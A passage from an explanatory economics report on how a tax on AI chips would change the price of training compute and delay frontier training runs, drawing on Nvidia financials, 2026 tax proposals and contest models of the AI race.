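# How much a chip tax would delay frontier AI training runs

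## What a chip tax is and what delay would mean

A chip tax is a tax on AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. A government might impose one to raise money or to slow the development of AI. How well it would slow development depends on how much it would delay the next record training run. Suppose a tax doubled the price of every AI chip. A developer that doubled its chip budget would lose no time. A developer that didn't raise its budget in response to the tax could buy only half as many chips, and would have to wait until chip prices fell or its budget grew enough to make up the difference. Real developers fall somewhere between these two cases, and the length of the delay depends on how much they would raise their budgets.

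### Chips, compute and training runs

An AI chip, or accelerator, performs many multiplications and additions at once, and these make up most of the work of training and running a model. Each one is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Compute is the amount of calculation, in FLOP, that a developer uses or has available. Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processing units (GPUs) for this work, while Google, Amazon and Huawei design their own chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, counts all of these in its data on chip ownership.

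The compute of a training run is the number of chips times the speed each sustains times the length of the run. A hundred thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days. To reach 10²⁷ FLOP in that time, a developer needs about 290,000 of these chips. A frontier training run uses about as much compute as any developer has yet used for a single model, so the size that counts as "frontier" keeps rising.

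Several of the companies that train frontier models own few chips. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google and Meta have in-house frontier developers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud providers, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. A chip tax would therefore affect these two mostly through higher rent. It would also affect many buyers who don't train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

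### Taxing chips, taxing use, taxing tokens

The chip tax considered here is an excise, a tax on one kind of good. The government collects it once, when the manufacturer sells the chip or the importer brings it into the country. The rate could be a fixed sum per chip or a percentage of the price. Owners owe nothing more however much they use the chip, and they owe nothing on chips they installed before the law took effect.

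In public debate, "compute tax" often refers to both a chip tax and rather different taxes. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, a working paper for the Brookings Institution, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) separate taxes on a stock from taxes on a flow. They class a tax on computing hardware as a tax on capital, because the hardware is a stock of productive equipment. A tax on what the hardware produces is a tax on a flow, and their main example is the token tax. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and providers usually bill customers by the token. If only final consumers pay the token tax, Korinek and Lockwood class it as a tax on consumption. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), who favour a token tax, describe it in *Position* as a markup at the point of sale. At a rate of 10 percent, a company that bills a dollar's worth of tokens owes ten cents. They also consider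 a tax on each FLOP, another tax on a flow.

The choice of tax matters a good deal for the timing of training runs. A model in training has no customers yet, so a token tax can affect the run only indirectly, by reducing the income that pays for it. A tax on every FLOP would apply to the run itself and rise with its size. A chip excise also makes the run more expensive, but it does so by raising the price of equipment, whether the chips are used for experiments, training or serving customers. It gives owners a reason to keep chips longer and leave them idle less, which a tax per FLOP does not. Irwin and colleagues rate the risk to innovation as high for a FLOP tax and low for a token tax, and count this in favour of the token tax. Given the same ratings, someone who wanted to slow frontier training would favour the FLOP tax.

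### The proposals of 2026

The idea moved quickly from academic discussion to Congress. In May 2026 Anton Korinek told the Wall Street Journal that six months earlier one would have heard of a compute tax only "in very select circles" (PYMNTS, *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground*, 2026). By August several plans were before American legislators, and Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes the main ones. Senator Ron Wyden proposed taxing the gross receipts of data-centre operators and ending several tax breaks for data centres. Representative Andrea Salinas introduced a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centres above one megawatt, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax tokens at a rate tied to the unemployment rate and spend the money on job programmes. Senator Bernie Sanders's June bill, the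 *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate), would put an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity" to finance a public investment fund.

None of the four puts a tax on chips. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) has a separate category for chip taxes, which contains only a tax on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. The United States introduced a tariff on some advanced AI chips in January 2026, but the order exempts imports for American data centres, for research and development and for nearly every other domestic use (Reason, 2026), so the leading American developers can fill their data centres at home without paying it. Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops* describes a plan for wider tariffs that could cover data-centre servers, with possible exemptions for companies that invest in American chipmaking.

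Most of these plans aim to raise money for displaced workers, local communities or the public at large. Korinek and Lockwood likewise analyse only revenue, not the use of taxes to steer behaviour. A smaller group wants to slow automation or AI development. The economist Simon Johnson called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation", a remark that Albrecht (2026) quotes and disputes in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) list three purposes for AI taxes: to correct harm, to redistribute gains and costs, and to pay for oversight. They include risks from rapid frontier development among the harms. The most explicit design for slowing AI comes from a blogger, felipecalerof, whose post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a progressive tax on the compute that companies use for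 research and development, with a hard cap above it and a further cap on single training runs. felipecalerof includes the caps because a tax is an indirect tool, arguing that a government could forbid runs above 10²⁷ FLOP but would find it very hard to pick a tax rate with the same effect.

Economists who oppose a compute tax mostly object that it falls on an intermediate good, something firms use to make other things. Albrecht cites a standard result in tax theory, from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, that governments should keep production efficient by taxing final goods instead. Korinek and Lockwood accept this principle for the present economy, and in a shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (2026), they compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, adds in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that the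 tax would hold back productivity and drive investment abroad. These critics agree with advocates of slowing AI that the tax would slow it, but disagree about whether that is desirable. Neither Albrecht nor ITIF estimates the size of the effect, and an inefficient tax can still delay the next large training run very little.

### Elasticity, and why revenue and slowing conflict

The size of the effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought falls when the price rises by one percent. If the price rises by 10 percent and ε is 0.5, chip purchases fall by 5 percent, but total spending rises by 4.5 percent (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045). If ε is 1.5, purchases fall by 15 percent and total spending falls by 6.5 percent (1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935). Economists call demand inelastic when ε is below 1, in which case buyers spend more in total after a price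 rise.

This percentage rule fails for large price changes. If the price doubles and ε = 1.5, it implies that buyers cut their purchases by an impossible 150 percent. The usual remedy is to assume that ε is the same at every price, so multiplying the price by m multiplies the quantity by m^(−ε). The table applies this formula to buyers who spent $100 before a tax doubled the price.

| | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.5 |
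|---|---|---|
| Quantity bought | 29% less | 65% less |
| Buyers' total spending, tax included | $141 | $71 |
| Tax revenue | $71 | $35 |

The same tax raises twice as much money where it slows purchases least. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a post for the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel make this tradeoff their main objection to the 2026 proposals. They argue that a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI down. They also argue that the base of a tax on training compute shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

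The conflict between raising revenue and slowing AI is real, but a little narrower than they make it sound. It holds when comparing different elasticities at the same tax rate, as the table does. But a government can choose only the rate, and when demand is inelastic, a higher rate both raises more revenue and reduces chip purchases. Revenue has a peak only when ε is above 1, at a tax rate of 1/(ε − 1), which for ε = 1.5 is 200 percent of the pre-tax price. Beyond that rate, further slowing reduces revenue. Slowing AI does take a very heavy tax when demand is inelastic. To halve purchases, the price must quadruple at ε = 0.5, but rise only 59 percent at ε = 1.5. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, expects tax rates near 100 percent to shrink AI spending dramatically. That may be right, but it assumes that demand is fairly elastic, which is uncertain.

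### Delay

In this report, delay means how much later the first training run of a given size finishes because of the tax. Suppose the first run ten times as large as today's largest would finish in January 2029 without the tax and in July 2029 with it. The delay is then six months, even if a different company finishes first in each case.

The effect of a tax can also be measured as a shortfall, meaning how much smaller the largest run of a given year would be. A large shortfall can go with a short delay. Developers with 29 percent less compute than they would otherwise have had catch up within months if the compute used in record runs is growing fast, but take years if it is growing slowly. A delay in compute is also different from a delay in what AI systems can do. Researchers keep finding algorithms that get the same result from fewer operations, so a developer with fewer chips may still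 reach a given ability at nearly the original date. Analysts account for this by using effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms.

All this assumes that the tax covers the chip purchases of every leading developer, wherever it builds, which sets aside the most common political objection, that AI development would move abroad. CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* quotes Senator Mike Rounds warning that if the United States taxes AI "it goes elsewhere", and Albrecht expects a purely American tax to push training runs to Canada or the Gulf states. The objection is strong against a tax by one country. A tax at the point of manufacture would be harder to avoid, because Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced chips by Reason's figure, but it would need Taiwan's cooperation. Chinese companies, the most obvious candidates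 to stay outside any agreement, owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

The tax raises the price of chips by the amount sellers pass on to buyers, which raises the cost of compute. Developers then buy less compute than they otherwise would, and ε measures how much less. The delay is the time it takes for cheaper hardware and growing budgets to make up the shortfall.

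## How a chip tax changes the price of training compute

A 100 percent tax on AI chips would probably not double the cost of training a model. Sellers might cut their own prices to keep customers, so that buyers paid less than twice the old price. A training run also needs buildings, cooling and electricity, which a chip tax leaves alone. The price multiplier, m, takes account of both. It is the all-in cost of a unit of compute with the tax, divided by the cost without it. If chips make up a share s of the all-in cost, and the price buyers pay for chips rises by a fraction r, then

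m = 1 + s × r

If chips are 60 percent of the cost of training compute and their price rises by half, the total cost is multiplied by 1.3, so m is 1.3. The tax rate here is a percentage of the seller's price. At a rate of 100 percent, if a buyer pays $200 for a chip, $100 goes to the seller and $100 to the government.

### Who bears the tax

Supply and demand determine who bears the burden of a chip tax, regardless of who is legally required to pay it. Suppose chipmakers can produce only a million chips this year, because the factories that make memory or package the finished chips are already at full capacity, and buyers take all of them at $100 each. If the government imposes a 100 percent tax and sellers still charge $100, buyers face a price of $200 and want fewer than a million chips. Sellers are left with unsold stock, so they cut their price until buyers want the full million again.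 At that point the price with tax is back at $100, of which the seller keeps $50. Buyers get as many chips as before at the same price, so the tax doesn't delay any training runs.

Suppose that many competing sellers can each make any number of chips for $100 each, and that competition has pushed the price down to that cost. No seller can accept less than $100 after tax and stay in business, so with a $100 tax on each chip, buyers pay $200. Pass-through, the share of the tax added to the price buyers pay, is then 100 percent.

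Most competitive markets lie in between. Let η be the price elasticity of supply, the percentage by which sellers increase production when the price they receive rises by one percent. A 1 percent tax opens a 1 percent gap between what buyers pay and what sellers keep, so if the buyers' price rises by x percent, the sellers' price falls by 1 − x percent. Buyers cut their purchases by εx percent, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, and sellers cut production by η(1 − x) percent. These two cuts must match, so x = η/(η + ε). With ε at 0.5, buyers bear half the tax if η is 0.5 and 90 percent of it if η is 4.5. Chipmakers can change production only a little within a few months but a great deal within a few years, so the buyers' share should grow with time. Less elastic demand also raises the buyers' share, but it makes buyers respond less to the price they face, which is a problem for anyone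 who wants to slow AI.

### Sellers with market power

Most spending on AI chips goes to Nvidia, at margins that Epoch AI calls relatively high. Nvidia has enough market power to set its own prices, so the effect of a tax depends on how demand responds to prices well above today's.

Without a tax, a chip that costs $25 to make might earn its maker the most profit at a price of $100. Under a 100 percent tax, the maker keeps half of what the buyer pays. If the buyer pays P, the profit per chip is P/2 − 25, which is half of P − 50. The maker therefore chooses the same price as an untaxed company whose chips cost $50 to make, so the tax affects the price in the same way as a $25 rise in production cost.

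How much of that $25 reaches the buyer depends on the shape of the demand curve. If demand is linear, each $1 increase in price reduces sales by the same amount, until nobody buys at some price A. At a price P, sales are proportional to A − P and profit is proportional to (P − cost) × (A − P), so the most profitable price is halfway between the cost and A. If that price is $100 when the cost is $25, A must be $175. When the cost rises to $50, the most profitable price rises to $112.50, so the buyer pays $12.50 of the $25 increase.

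If demand instead has constant elasticity, sales are proportional to P^(−ε), and the most profitable price is always the cost times ε/(ε − 1). A price four times the cost implies an ε of 1.33. When the cost doubles to $50, the most profitable price also doubles, to $200.

A seller with market power and a fixed supply is in the same position as competing sellers with a fixed supply. It could hold chips back to raise the price, but if it wanted to sell every chip at $100 before the tax, it will generally still sell them all after a moderate tax. The table assumes it does.

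| After a 100 percent tax | Buyer pays | Seller keeps | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed supply | $100 | $50 | No change |
| Linear demand | $112.50 | $56.25 | 17% fewer |
| Constant elasticity (ε = 1.33) | $200 | $100 | 60% fewer |

In the fixed-supply case, the seller's $50 still covers the $25 cost. If the elasticity of demand, ε, is constant, a dominant seller would gain by holding chips back at this tax rate only if ε were below 2. If it had already paid for the parts, so that leaving a chip unsold saved no money, it would gain only if ε were below 1.

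The linear and constant-elasticity curves both have an elasticity of 1.33 at $100, so they give the same response to small price changes around that point. Buyers' reactions to such changes therefore could not show which curve is right. The curves differ only at high prices, where nobody has data.

A fixed tax per chip would raise the buyer's price more than a percentage tax would. A $100 charge raises the maker's cost from $25 to $125, and the maker cannot reduce the charge by lowering its price. The buyer then pays $150 if demand is linear and $500 if the elasticity of demand is constant. The $500 figure is too extreme to take literally, but a government that wanted higher chip prices, and not just revenue, would have good reason to prefer a fixed tax.

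### What Nvidia's margin implies

The example's numbers resemble Nvidia's. For the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia reported a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of 74.8 percent, so on average about $25 of every $100 in sales covered production.

Economists use the Lerner rule to infer the elasticity of demand, ε, from a company's profit margin. Suppose a chip costs $25 to make and sells for $100, a margin of 0.75. If the company raises the price by 1 percent, or $1, it gains $1 on each chip it still sells, but it loses ε percent of its sales and $75 of profit on each lost sale. The loss is therefore $0.75 × ε for each chip it used to sell. At the most profitable price, the gain and the loss cancel, so ε is 1/0.75, or 1.33. In general, ε is one divided by the margin.

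This is weak evidence about Nvidia's customers. The rule uses the cost of making one more chip, while gross margin reflects average cost. The rule also assumes that the company could sell more chips by cutting its price, which a company short of parts can't do. If Nvidia charges the highest price at which it can sell its limited supply, its true ε is probably above 1.33, because it would profit from cutting its price and selling more if it had the supply. If it charges less than that and keeps customers waiting, it could raise its price slightly without losing sales, so its margin can't be used to estimate ε.

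Even a perfect estimate of Nvidia's ε would overstate the response to a chip tax. When Nvidia alone raises its price, some customers switch to AMD's chips, Google's TPUs or their own designs. Say a 10 percent price rise cuts Nvidia's sales by 13 percent, and rivals gain eight of those 13 points. Only the other five points are a drop in total chip purchases. A tax on every AI chip removes most of the gain from switching, so ε could be 0.5 for all chips together and 1.33 for Nvidia's alone. Nvidia could also pass on a tax more easily if its rivals had to pay it too.

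### How tight supply is

For the coming year, the market looks most like the fixed-supply case. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, finance chief Colette Kress told investors that customers' forecasts implied sales would double in the fiscal year ending January 2028. Nvidia expected growth of only about 70 percent because it could not get enough supplies, and it expected the shortage to last at least until the end of that fiscal year. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in November Kress, by then also interim chief executive, raised the growth forecast to 75 percent.

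These figures give a rough size for the queue. If customers want to buy twice as much and Nvidia can supply 75 percent more, demand can fall by an eighth before Nvidia ships fewer chips. With ε at 0.5, a tax could therefore raise the buyers' price by up to 31 percent and shorten the queue without reducing the number of chips sold. The real queue may be shorter than the forecasts imply, since buyers in a shortage often ask for more than they need.

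Nvidia has also committed to much of the next few years' production. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Because it has promised to buy the parts, it would have a strong reason to turn them into chips and sell them even with a tax.

Kress discussed the memory shortage at most length, but there are others. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, lists bottlenecks in chip factories, advanced packaging, high-bandwidth memory, power generation and grid connections. Chipmakers are slow to relieve them. *The AI economy could crash on mounting chip costs* (Lichtenberg and Kumar, 2026) points out that a new factory can cost tens of billions of dollars and take several years to build, and that its owner may not recover the money if demand crashes. Where memory is the scarce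 part, memory makers would also bear some of a chip tax, because chip designers would keep less from each sale and so bid less for memory.

But supply is not fixed for long. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that continues, the chips sold in the next twelve months will provide only about a tenth of the computing power sold over the next three years. Even if sellers absorbed the whole tax in the first year, that would make little difference to a training run planned for the third. By then, most of the chips would come from production that companies had not committed to when the tax began, so they would decide how much to build with the after-tax price in mind. Sellers would probably pass on little of the tax at first and more later, so a tax would delay next year's runs less than later ones.

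### Evidence from tariffs and price rises

The American chip tariff of January 2026 is not a direct test of how a tax changes the price of training compute, because it exempts chips for American data centres. The 25 percent duty covers chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Thomson Reuters' *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced AI chips under Section 232 authority* (2026). It applies to a narrow set of goods not meant for use in the United States, as the law firm White & Case explains in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. National Law Review gives the example of chips that a company imports and then re-exports to China. Under the data-centre exemption, $143.2 billion worth of processing units entered the country with almost no duty in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion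 of US server imports*.

The exemption may not last. A government review that could end it was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has since said that a broad chip tariff is coming, though companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States would not have to pay it (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

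In October CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, estimated in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) that including data centres in the tariffs would cost about $180 billion a year. Their inclusion was still hypothetical at the time.

Even the sales on which the duty is paid are weak evidence about pass-through. Kress said in August that H200 sales to China made up less than 1 percent of data-centre revenue and pulled down the company's average margin. The lower margin does not show that Nvidia absorbed the duty, because passing it on in full could also lower the margin. Suppose a $100 chip costs $25 to make, for a margin of 75 percent. If Nvidia raised the price to $125 and counted the $25 duty as a cost, its costs would be $50 and its margin would fall to 60 percent.

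Nvidia responded to higher memory costs by telling some of its largest customers in August to expect price rises of more than 15 percent, according to *Nvidia says it's raising some prices more than 15%* (Morganbesser, 2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, forecast that its gross margin would fall to between 71 and 72 percent around the end of 2026, then settle at 72 to 73 percent once the price rises took effect.

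A seller's percentage margin can fall even when it passes on all of a cost increase or more. Suppose a product costs $25 to make and sells for $100, a margin of 75 percent. If the price rises to $115 and the margin falls to 72.5 percent, the cost must have risen to about $31.60, so the seller has raised the price by $15 to cover $6.60 of extra cost. The price would have risen by about $3 under linear demand and about $26 under constant-elasticity demand. The $15 increase is roughly midway between them.

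This comparison is crude. The margin covers all of Nvidia's products, including a new generation of chips, while the price rises apply only to some. And a company with a queue of customers could have raised its prices even if its costs had stayed the same. Still, the episode is some evidence that Nvidia would not absorb most of a lasting tax.

### From chip prices to the cost of compute

The newest breakdown of data-centre costs comes from the same August call. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $60 billion, of which Nvidia could earn about $40 billion. That two-thirds share includes networking equipment and ordinary processors as well as AI chips, so a tax on AI chips alone would apply to a smaller share.

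On the other hand, chips wear out or become outdated much sooner than buildings, which raises their share of the yearly cost of compute. Suppose that AI chips account for $28 billion of Nvidia's $40 billion, that all the Nvidia equipment lasts five years, and that the other $20 billion of construction and equipment lasts twenty. The yearly cost is then $5.6 billion for AI chips, $2.4 billion for the other Nvidia equipment and $1 billion for the rest. Electricity at six cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $0.5 billion. AI chips make up 59 percent of the total. The $28 billion is a guess, and the total excludes interest and staff, but 60 percent seems a reasonable round figure.

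The running example therefore assumes that chips are 60 percent of the cost of compute, that the tax is 100 percent, and that sellers pass it on in full. For compute that used to cost $100, the tax raises the cost of the chips from $60 to $120 and leaves everything else at $40. The total is now $160, so m = 1.6.

Assuming full pass-through favours a longer delay. If the chip price rose by only 50 percent, m would be 1.3, and in the linear-demand case it would be 1.075. The chip share matters less. If chips were two-thirds of the cost, m would be 1.67 with full pass-through. A 25 percent tariff that covered American data centres would raise m to at most 1.15 at a 60 percent chip share, if sellers passed on no more than the duty.

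Because m describes the cost of compute, ε must also be measured against that cost rather than against chip prices. When chips are 60 percent of the cost of compute, a 1 percent rise in chip prices raises that cost by only 0.6 percent. If developers always need the same number of chips for a given amount of compute, an ε of 1.33 measured against chip prices therefore corresponds to about 2.2 measured against the cost of compute.

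### Chips designed in-house

A percentage tax would cost companies that design their own chips less. Epoch AI explains that Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners the cost of production plus a margin that is typically lower than Nvidia's. A tax on that payment would exclude most of the value that Nvidia's customers pay for in the chip price.

On Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, computing performance equal to one H100, an older Nvidia chip, cost about $11,200 for buyers of Nvidia's GB300 and about $4,400 for Google using its own TPU v6e. A 100 percent tax, fully passed on, would double both costs. If a unit of compute on Nvidia chips costs $60 for chips and $40 for everything else, the chips for the same unit on TPUs would cost about $24. If everything else still cost $40, the tax would raise Google's total from $64 to $88, so its m would be about 1.37 instead of 1.6. These figures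 rely on specification sheets and leave out Google's design costs, so its real advantage is probably smaller.

In-house chips are already produced in large numbers. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined computing power equal to that of 2 million H100s. A percentage tax would encourage more developers to follow Google, and the industry-wide m would gradually fall as they did. A government could prevent this by charging a fixed sum per unit of computing performance. If that sum were $60 for the unit in this example, the cost on Nvidia chips would still rise to $160, while the cost on TPUs would rise from $64 to $124, an m of 1.94.

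Nvidia could also reduce the tax by lowering its sale price and taking more of its revenue from rentals. It already offers some cloud companies a deal in which it guarantees part of their revenue and takes a share of their rental income on top of the sale price. If it sold a $100 chip at its $25 cost and collected the other $75 from rentals, a 100 percent tax on the sale would be $25. The buyer would pay a total of $125 instead of $200, and m would be 1.15, unless the government taxed the rental share too.

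## Why developers might or might not buy less when compute costs more

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on compute, and a tax makes compute 1.6 times as expensive. To keep buying the same amount, the developer must spend another $6 billion a year. If its budget is fixed, its $10 billion buys 1/1.6 as much compute as before, or 37.5 percent less. A developer with a fixed budget buys compute in inverse proportion to its price, so its price elasticity of demand, ε, is 1. A developer that raises its budget to cover part of the tax has an ε below 1.

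### Compute as an investment

A developer that can choose its budget will buy compute until one more unit brings in only as much as it costs. Let C be the amount of compute and p its price. If every doubling of compute adds the same amount of value, the total value is a × ln C for some constant a, and one more unit adds a/C. The developer stops buying when a/C = p, so pC = a. Its total spending is therefore a at any price, and ε is again 1.

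Value may grow faster than that. If it grows in proportion to C^α, with α between 0 and 1, one more unit of compute adds value proportional to C^(α−1). The developer buys until this added value equals the price, which makes C proportional to p^(−1/(1−α)), so ε = 1/(1 − α). At α = 0.5, four times the compute is worth twice as much and ε is 2, so a developer facing a price 1.6 times as high buys 61 percent less. At α = 0.9, ε is 10 and the developer buys 99 percent less. The developer with the most to gain from scale cuts back the most because, when α is close to 1, the value of an extra unit barely falls as purchases grow. The developer therefore has to cut its purchases enormously before the last unit is worth the new price.

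This pattern no longer holds when α reaches 1. Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans*, models people who invest in their own skills, and applies the same reasoning to companies that train chatbots. In one version, skill grows with the logarithm of investment and earnings grow exponentially with skill, so earnings are proportional to investment raised to a power c. If c is below 1, there is a best amount to invest, but if c is above 1, each extra dollar earns more than the last and companies invest as much as they can borrow. A borrowing limit is a fixed budget, so ε falls back to 1 as long as the tax doesn't change the limit. Kuhle estimates c from American household incomes, which can't be used to infer its value for AI.

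A model's value could also level off as training compute grows. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) compares a developer that multiplies its training compute by 3.6 every year with one that never spends more than $1,000 on a model. The larger developer's lead in prediction error first widens and then shrinks, because returns to compute diminish. If a model's value approached a ceiling, with the remaining gap proportional to C^(−β), the same calculation would give ε = 1/(1 + β), which is always below 1. At β = 0.5, ε is 0.67 and a developer would buy 27 percent less compute. However, customers might greatly value small improvements in prediction error, in which case a model's value would not level off even though its error did.

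### Fixed targets

Some developers may want a particular model and have no use for a smaller one. Say a developer believes that a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would produce a model able to automate AI research, and that this model would be worth $30 billion. If the compute costs $10 billion before the tax, the developer buys the same amount at any price multiplier, m, up to 3, and none above that. Its ε is zero until m reaches 3. If chips make up 60 percent of the cost of compute, a fully passed-on tax would have to be 333 percent to raise m to 3. A government that tried a 50 percent tax and saw no effect could not tell from that how close the developer was to abandoning the run.

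If a developer's target is to match a rival, a tax on all developers changes that target. A developer that alone faced higher prices might pay whatever it took to keep up. But if the leader has a fixed budget and responds to the tax by training with 37.5 percent less compute, followers also need 37.5 percent less to match it. Demand for compute stays inelastic only if the leader is aiming for a size that does not depend on what others build.

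Even a developer with a fixed target may reach it later. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals who decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy pays I and wins a prize worth V if the system turns out to be safe, which has probability π. If the loser gets nothing, each rival prefers leading to following once V exceeds I/π. With I at $30 billion and π at 0.6, that happens when the prize reaches $50 billion. If I were entirely the cost of compute, m = 1.6 would raise I to $48 billion and the prize needed to $80 billion. A prize that doubled every year would take about eight months longer to reach that level. The winner would buy as much compute as before, but later. The delay would be somewhat shorter in Tan's full model, where π rises as researchers get more time to work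 on safety.

### Contests between developers

In the standard economic model of a race, named after Gordon Tullock, developers buy less compute when its price rises, although people often argue that developers in a race will pay any price. In the model, several rivals compete for one prize worth V, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of all the compute they buy. If one rival buys x and the others together buy Y, its chance is x/(x + Y), and one more unit of compute raises that chance by about Y/(x + Y)². The rival keeps buying until the expected gain from another unit, V × Y/(x + Y)², falls to the price of a unit, p, which happens at a smaller x when p is higher.

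When n rivals are alike, Y is (n − 1)x, and the condition becomes

px = V(n − 1)/n²

The left side of the equation is what each rival spends, and the right side does not include the price of compute. Three rivals competing for $90 billion spend $20 billion each. If compute becomes 1.6 times as expensive, they still spend $20 billion each but buy 37.5 percent less compute, so ε is 1. Each rival's chance of winning is still one in three, because only relative amounts of compute matter in this contest and all three cut back equally. Each rival's expected profit is still $10 billion.

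Other contest models lead to the same result. In *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), a parameter τ measures how strongly extra spending improves a rival's chances. If τ is not too large, each rival spends τV(n − 1)/n², which again does not depend on the price. *Search Contests* (2026) covers rivals who pay for repeated random draws in the hope of a good result, somewhat like researchers running experiments. Together they spend the full value of the prize, so when a draw costs twice as much, they make half as many draws.

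*Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) also implies an ε of 1 when measured against the price the developer actually pays, although effort in its model falls only with the square root of a cost parameter, which looks like an ε of 0.5. The square root appears because the cost of effort rises with its square. For compute, this would mean that a developer pays more per unit the more it buys. A 1 percent rise in the cost parameter then reduces purchases by about 0.5 percent, and the smaller purchase offsets part of the rise in the price per unit, which ends up only 0.5 percent higher.

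The rivals may face different costs. In the earlier comparison, a unit of compute cost $64 on Google's in-house chips and $100 on Nvidia's before the tax, and $88 and $160 after it. In a two-way contest between Google and a rival using Nvidia chips, the tax raises Google's share of the compute, and so its chance of winning, from 61 to 65 percent. Google buys 30 percent less compute, and its rival buys 40 percent less.

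A race by itself therefore does not make demand inelastic. If better models create a bigger market, so that the prize grows as total compute to the power a, demand becomes more elastic, and ε is 1/(1 − a), the same as for a single investor. A race produces an ε well below 1 only with a further assumption, such as a minimum size below which a model cannot compete.

### Published models of the AI race

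Few models of the AI race include a price for compute. The most relevant is in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023). In this model, developers buy compute at a price r and divide it between performance and safety. Performance grows as compute to the power β, and a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically to study how the price affects the risk of disaster, and did not report a price elasticity of demand for compute. Without the risk of disaster, their model is a Tullock contest with τ = β. Two developers with β = 0.5 would then each spend an eighth of the prize on compute, whatever its price.

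Including the risk of disaster changes the result slightly, because a disaster destroys the prize. Jensen and colleagues found that more expensive compute makes disaster less likely only if safety gets harder to achieve fast enough as performance improves. If safety and performance both grow as the square root of compute, a 1 percent gain in performance has to reduce safety by more than 1 percent. If this condition holds and disaster is already fairly unlikely, a higher compute price makes winning more valuable, so developers would spend somewhat more on performance and ε for that spending would be slightly below 1. If the condition fails, ε would be slightly above 1.

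*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources to divide between speed and safety, and finds that more resources per firm always bring the expected arrival of AGI forward. If the pool is money, a tax reduces what it can buy. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance at a constant speed until they decide to stop, so the model includes no purchases for a tax to reduce.

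In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that compute doubles every six months regardless of what developers do, and that they choose only how much of it goes to research. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens that period from 18 to 22.1 months. Research depends on the share multiplied by total compute, so a tax that halved compute throughout the period would also add 4.1 months. The delay is short because Gan assumes that compute grows very fast and that research speed rises only with the square root of compute. These are scenario assumptions, not estimates, but they show that even a high ε need not mean a long delay.

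### Replacing compute with researchers

Developers also pay researchers, who can partly replace compute by designing better experiments or more efficient models. John Hicks and Alfred Marshall worked out how demand for one input depends on the others. If compute is a share s of a developer's costs,

ε = (1 − s)σ + sη

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. If compute becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to researchers, developers use σ percent less compute per researcher. The other elasticity, η, is the price elasticity of demand for the AI services developers sell.

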